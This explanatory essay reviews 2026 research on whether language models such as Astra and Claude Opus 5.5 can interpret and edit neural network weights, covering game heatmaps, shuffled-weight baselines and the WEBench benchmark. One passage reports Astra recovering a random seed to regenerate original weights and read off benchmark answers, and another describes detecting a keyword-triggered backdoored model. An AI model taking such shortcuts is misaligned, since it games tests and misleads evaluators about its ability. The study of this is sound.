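In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) turned these weights into heatmaps with three lines of Python. The paddle in Breakout is visible as a line along the bottom row, and Pac-Man's maze is just as distinctive. Goedecke thinks a person could immediately name at least three of the four games from the pictures.

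Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) explain the pattern in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. If the agent never stands on a square, training never adjusts the weights from that square in the agent channel, so they stay small. The heatmap therefore mostly shows where things appeared during training rather than how the network responds to them.

To see whether Astra could read more than the layout, the researchers trained networks on three games of their own and asked Astra about each one three times. One was a version of Whac-A-Mole with nine holes. Astra found them all and named the game every time, but it got the main action wrong, concluding that the agent collects a mole by stepping on it. In another game, a falling asteroid has to dodge bullets from a spaceship. Astra described the movements well but missed that the ship fires the bullets, and called the game Frogger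 in all three runs.

Astra did better only once, in one of three runs on the third game. In this game, the agent never leaves the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra reasoned that these two actions had strong weights although the agent never moved up or down, so they must do something else, probably shoot. It gave this answer 64 per cent confidence. This is real reasoning about what a network does, but someone with only Astra's three answers would not have known which to believe.

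### Familiar datasets and shuffled weights

A reader can also get the right answer by recognising a familiar kind of network. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The model received all the weights of several image classifiers, about 125,000 for each, but no class names or tools.

Some of Opus's arithmetic was very good. It correctly worked out from one network's stored running averages that training had lasted about three steps. It also recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found that their output weights separate vehicles from animals. The dataset's ten classes are normally in a fixed order, with vehicles at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 and animals at the rest.

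Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus still used the weights to group those four outputs together, but it took their names from its memory of the usual order. For example, it labelled output 2 as a bird when it was an aeroplane.

When Ahmed shuffled the weights, Opus still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45 per cent confidence. It also described a satellite-image classifier that was 99.57 per cent accurate as a network for animal photographs. These results come mostly from single runs of one model, and Ahmed doesn't claim that they refute the original post.

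Shuffled weights give a useful baseline, because any success on them must come from guessing. Astra and Opus both named the original four games in all 12 attempts by Goworek and colleagues, and fell to chance on shuffled weights. Smaller models were much less reliable. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reports that Qwen 3.8 27B gave a correct answer for each of three games. Over 132 attempts by Goworek and colleagues, it was right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent on shuffled weights. So it does read something from the weights, but less reliably than Willison's three successes suggested.

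### A larger test with programming tools

Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, built a much larger test called WEBench. It has 210 tasks in 56 families, and each task has at least three instances, mostly with different networks. Some tasks are questions about a network, such as what its largest possible output is. Others require a change, such as repairing a network or merging two.

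Astra could write and run Python programs to analyse the weights. It could run the network at most 50 times and was not allowed to train anything or fit an answer to the network's outputs. The researchers left out instances that a set of simple methods could solve, or that guessing would solve more than 1 per cent of the time.

Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 instances, or 83 per cent. The table divides them by what determines the correct answer:

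| The answer depends on | Passed | Instances | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The weights alone | 448 | 448 | 100% |
| The weights and stated statistical assumptions | 256 | 271 | 94% |
| Behaviour on real data that Astra did not receive | 514 | 742 | 69% |

The total leaves out 149 failures on instances for which nobody had demonstrated a permitted solution. Counting them would lower it to 76 per cent. The researchers also added tasks while studying Astra's failures, so the percentages don't describe weight reading in general.

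The perfect score in the first row is still remarkable, because many of these networks were designed to be hard to read. One generator builds a recurrent network from counters and a small state machine, then shuffles and rescales its units using the symmetries described earlier.

### A cycle of 27 trillion steps

One family of tasks uses recurrent networks that run without input. Astra had to give the exact period, in steps, of each of a network's four outputs. A typical network has 23 ReLU units and about 650 numbers, and its units form counters.

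Two ReLU units are enough for a counter. This pair counts to three:

u_new = ReLU(u − 3v + 1)

v_new = ReLU(u − 3v − 1)

Starting from (0, 0), the pair (u, v) goes to (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1) and then back to (1, 0). The second unit fires every third step, and this period of 3 is visible in the weights. The counters in WEBench may be wired differently, but they also use pairs of units. Astra rescaled the units until every weight was a whole number, then read off each counter and its period.

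Other units fire only when several counters reach particular states at the same step. Suppose one counter reaches its state at steps 1, 5, 9 and so on, and another at steps 3, 9, 15 and so on. They coincide at step 9 and every 12 steps after that, because 12 is the lowest common multiple of their periods, 4 and 6. If the second counter reached its state at steps 2, 8, 14 and so on, they would never coincide, because the first counter's steps are all odd and the second's would all be even.

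The Chinese remainder theorem covers the general case. Suppose one event happens at step a and every m steps after that, and another happens at step b and every n steps after that. They coincide only if the greatest common divisor of m and n divides a − b. If it does, they coincide once every L steps, where L is the lowest common multiple of m and n.

In one network, two counters had periods of 152 and 428. Their greatest common divisor is 4, so they coincide every 152 × 428 / 4 = 16,264 steps. This event drives a chain of four more counters, which divide by 488, 234, 66 and 220. The last output therefore repeats after

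16,264 × 488 × 234 × 66 × 220 = 26,966,815,349,760 steps

One full cycle would take about ten months to run at a million steps per second. A single permitted run covered 1,024 steps. Astra got all 20 networks in this family right without running any of them.

A person can check this multiplication in a minute. Checking that the network contains those counters takes longer, but it has a definite answer and can be done a few weights at a time. These checks are a much better basis for trust than a confidence score next to the word "Frogger".

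### Mistakes on learned weights

A program constructed the networks of counters, and Astra passed all 478 instances with constructed weights. It passed about three quarters of the instances with learned weights, which accounted for 241 of its 243 failures. The other two failures came from a task that supplied no weights.

Among instances with learned weights, Astra failed 31 per cent when the answer depended on unseen data and 6 per cent when it did not, so learned weights were not the only difficulty. WEBench can't fully separate the effects of learned weights and unseen data, because every task that supplies weights and tests them on unseen real data uses learned weights.

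In one task, Astra had to change a classifier of 20 dog and cat breeds so that it recognised ten pairs of similar breeds instead. The classifier's last layer has one row of weights per breed and multiplies each row by a list of features. Astra was given ten such networks. In each, it gave every pair the average, or nearly the average, of the two breeds' rows, and all ten networks failed.

With two features, the rows for a pair might be (3, 0) and (0, 3). A photograph of the first breed with features (1, 0) scores 3 on its own row but only 1.5 on the average row, (1.5, 1.5), so another class with a score of 2 would win. Taking the larger number in each position gives (3, 3), which keeps the score at 3. This works because the features are never negative. When the researchers added that fact to the instructions, Astra found the rule on its own and passed eight of ten. Astra could have established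 the fact from the network but hadn't checked.

Astra also had trouble naming outputs, as Opus did in Ahmed's experiment. When the outputs of a 12-breed classifier were shuffled and Astra received at most three of the names, it passed 2 of 12 instances. It matched breeds to outputs by how similar the outputs' weights were, so it failed an instance if it mixed up two look-alike breeds.

Many mistakes went unnoticed because Astra did not run the network. In 163 of its 243 failures, it never ran it. On tasks that depended on unseen data, Astra failed 41 per cent of the instances where it did not run the network and 20 per cent of those where it ran it at least once. The tasks differed between the two groups, so running the network may not explain the whole gap.

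Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave seven more models 30 instances from ten tasks. Astra 6.2, a later version of Astra, passed 97 per cent, against 43 per cent for Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 76 per cent, and the three models with openly available weights each passed at most 20 per cent. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, because the researchers chose instances on which Astra had done worst and did not rerun Astra. It had passed 59 per cent of all instances of those tasks. But on the 15 instances with unseen photographs, passes rose from 1 to 14, so later models may soon overcome a limit found in Astra.

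*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested a different set of models on 42 tasks, some involving networks of up to 7 billion weights. On the reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.93 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.74. In another set of tasks, the models had to judge whether an edit was impossible or only difficult. Three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly chance, and GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.26. The scores may be too low because the researchers gave zero to every run their software flagged for a possible rule violation, before anyone had reviewed it.

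### Search and other shortcuts

A successful edit doesn't prove that the model that made it understood the weights. The most widely reported result in the original post was an improvement in the mathematics score of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of space. Astra identified a direction in the residual stream associated with these loops and edited 0.016 per cent of the weights to counteract it. Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that this removed an obstacle without adding any mathematical ability.

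Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, found that most of Astra's work was trial and error. Astra spent about eight hours and 28 runs choosing which weights to change and by how much. Barry wrote this choice as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Solving it twice took about two minutes and gave an edit that did the same job while changing an eighth as many weights. Astra had still found a useful direction to push against, but choosing the edit did not require knowing in detail what each weight does.

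Astra also found shortcuts in early versions of WEBench. In some networks, training had left some weights at their random starting values. In 15 of 25 attempts, Astra worked out the seed of the random number generator, which in one task let it regenerate the original weights and read off the answers. The researchers excluded these results and rebuilt the tasks. Astra's passes on the task of naming shuffled outputs then fell from four of five to none.

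Goworek and colleagues found similar limits when they asked Astra to pick out a tampered language model from its weights, without running any code. The tampered model had 190 million weights and produced gibberish whenever it saw a secret keyword. When the researchers had added the bad examples throughout training, Astra chose correctly in all 10 runs. When they had added them at the end, it chose correctly in 7 of 10, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in six.

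Astra got its perfect score without finding the keyword. It noticed that some rare tokens had trained weights in one model and nearly untouched weights in the other. It took these tokens for the trigger, but they more likely came from the gibberish. Its answer would help someone decide which model to investigate, but not what to fix.

### Written networks and trained networks

The closest published work to a comparison of symbolic and dense networks involves networks that Astra wrote itself. When Takehi and colleagues asked for a network that plays Breakout, Astra planned a strategy and translated it into weights. Only 815 of the network's 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many of its units work as on/off switches. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in 21 transformers that language models had written for language tasks. In these transformers, 99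 per cent of the weights were zero, and 95 per cent of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two.

Goworek and colleagues gave one of Astra's Breakout networks to Astra and Opus 5.5 in separate sessions and asked for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The models also agreed on how the network works. It ignores the bricks. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there.

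These networks are much like symbolic function networks, with few connections and a planned job for each unit. The trained game networks use nearly all their weights, and Astra recovered little more than the layout from them. This fits the view that sparse, planned weights are easier for both models and people to read.

But the two tests were different. For the written network, the models had Python, the rules of the game and instructions to produce a program. For the trained ones, Astra had no tools and only had to describe the game. The networks also played differently, so they did not compute the same function. The automated descriptions of weights in sparse transformers don't provide a like-for-like comparison either, because the language model was given information about where each weight mattered, not the weights themselves.

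WEBench includes three problems that each come in two versions, one with common units and one with sines or triangle waves. Astra passed all 15 instances with the unusual units, so it isn't limited to familiar ones. In another task, it rebuilt ReLU networks from layers of sines, absolute values and products. It often used a sine only to pass a number along, since sin(0.001z)/0.001 is almost exactly z. Knowing that such a network contains sines therefore tells a reader very little about its function.

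Nobody seems to have given a language model a symbolic function network and a dense network for the same function and compared the results. Small constructed networks probably wouldn't show a difference, because Astra already reads those almost perfectly. The test would need learned weights, the same tools for both networks, and a formula or program as the answer, so that another program could check it on new inputs.

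A language model might add little to the reading of an OccamNet, because a short conventional program already decodes the most probable path, and a person has to check that program only once. With a dense network, a person has to check the language model's account each time, because the model may have found the mechanism, recognised a familiar dataset or made an unchecked assumption. That checking is feasible for the networks tested so far. The learned networks in WEBench have at most about 400,000 weights, and none of its networks is a language model.
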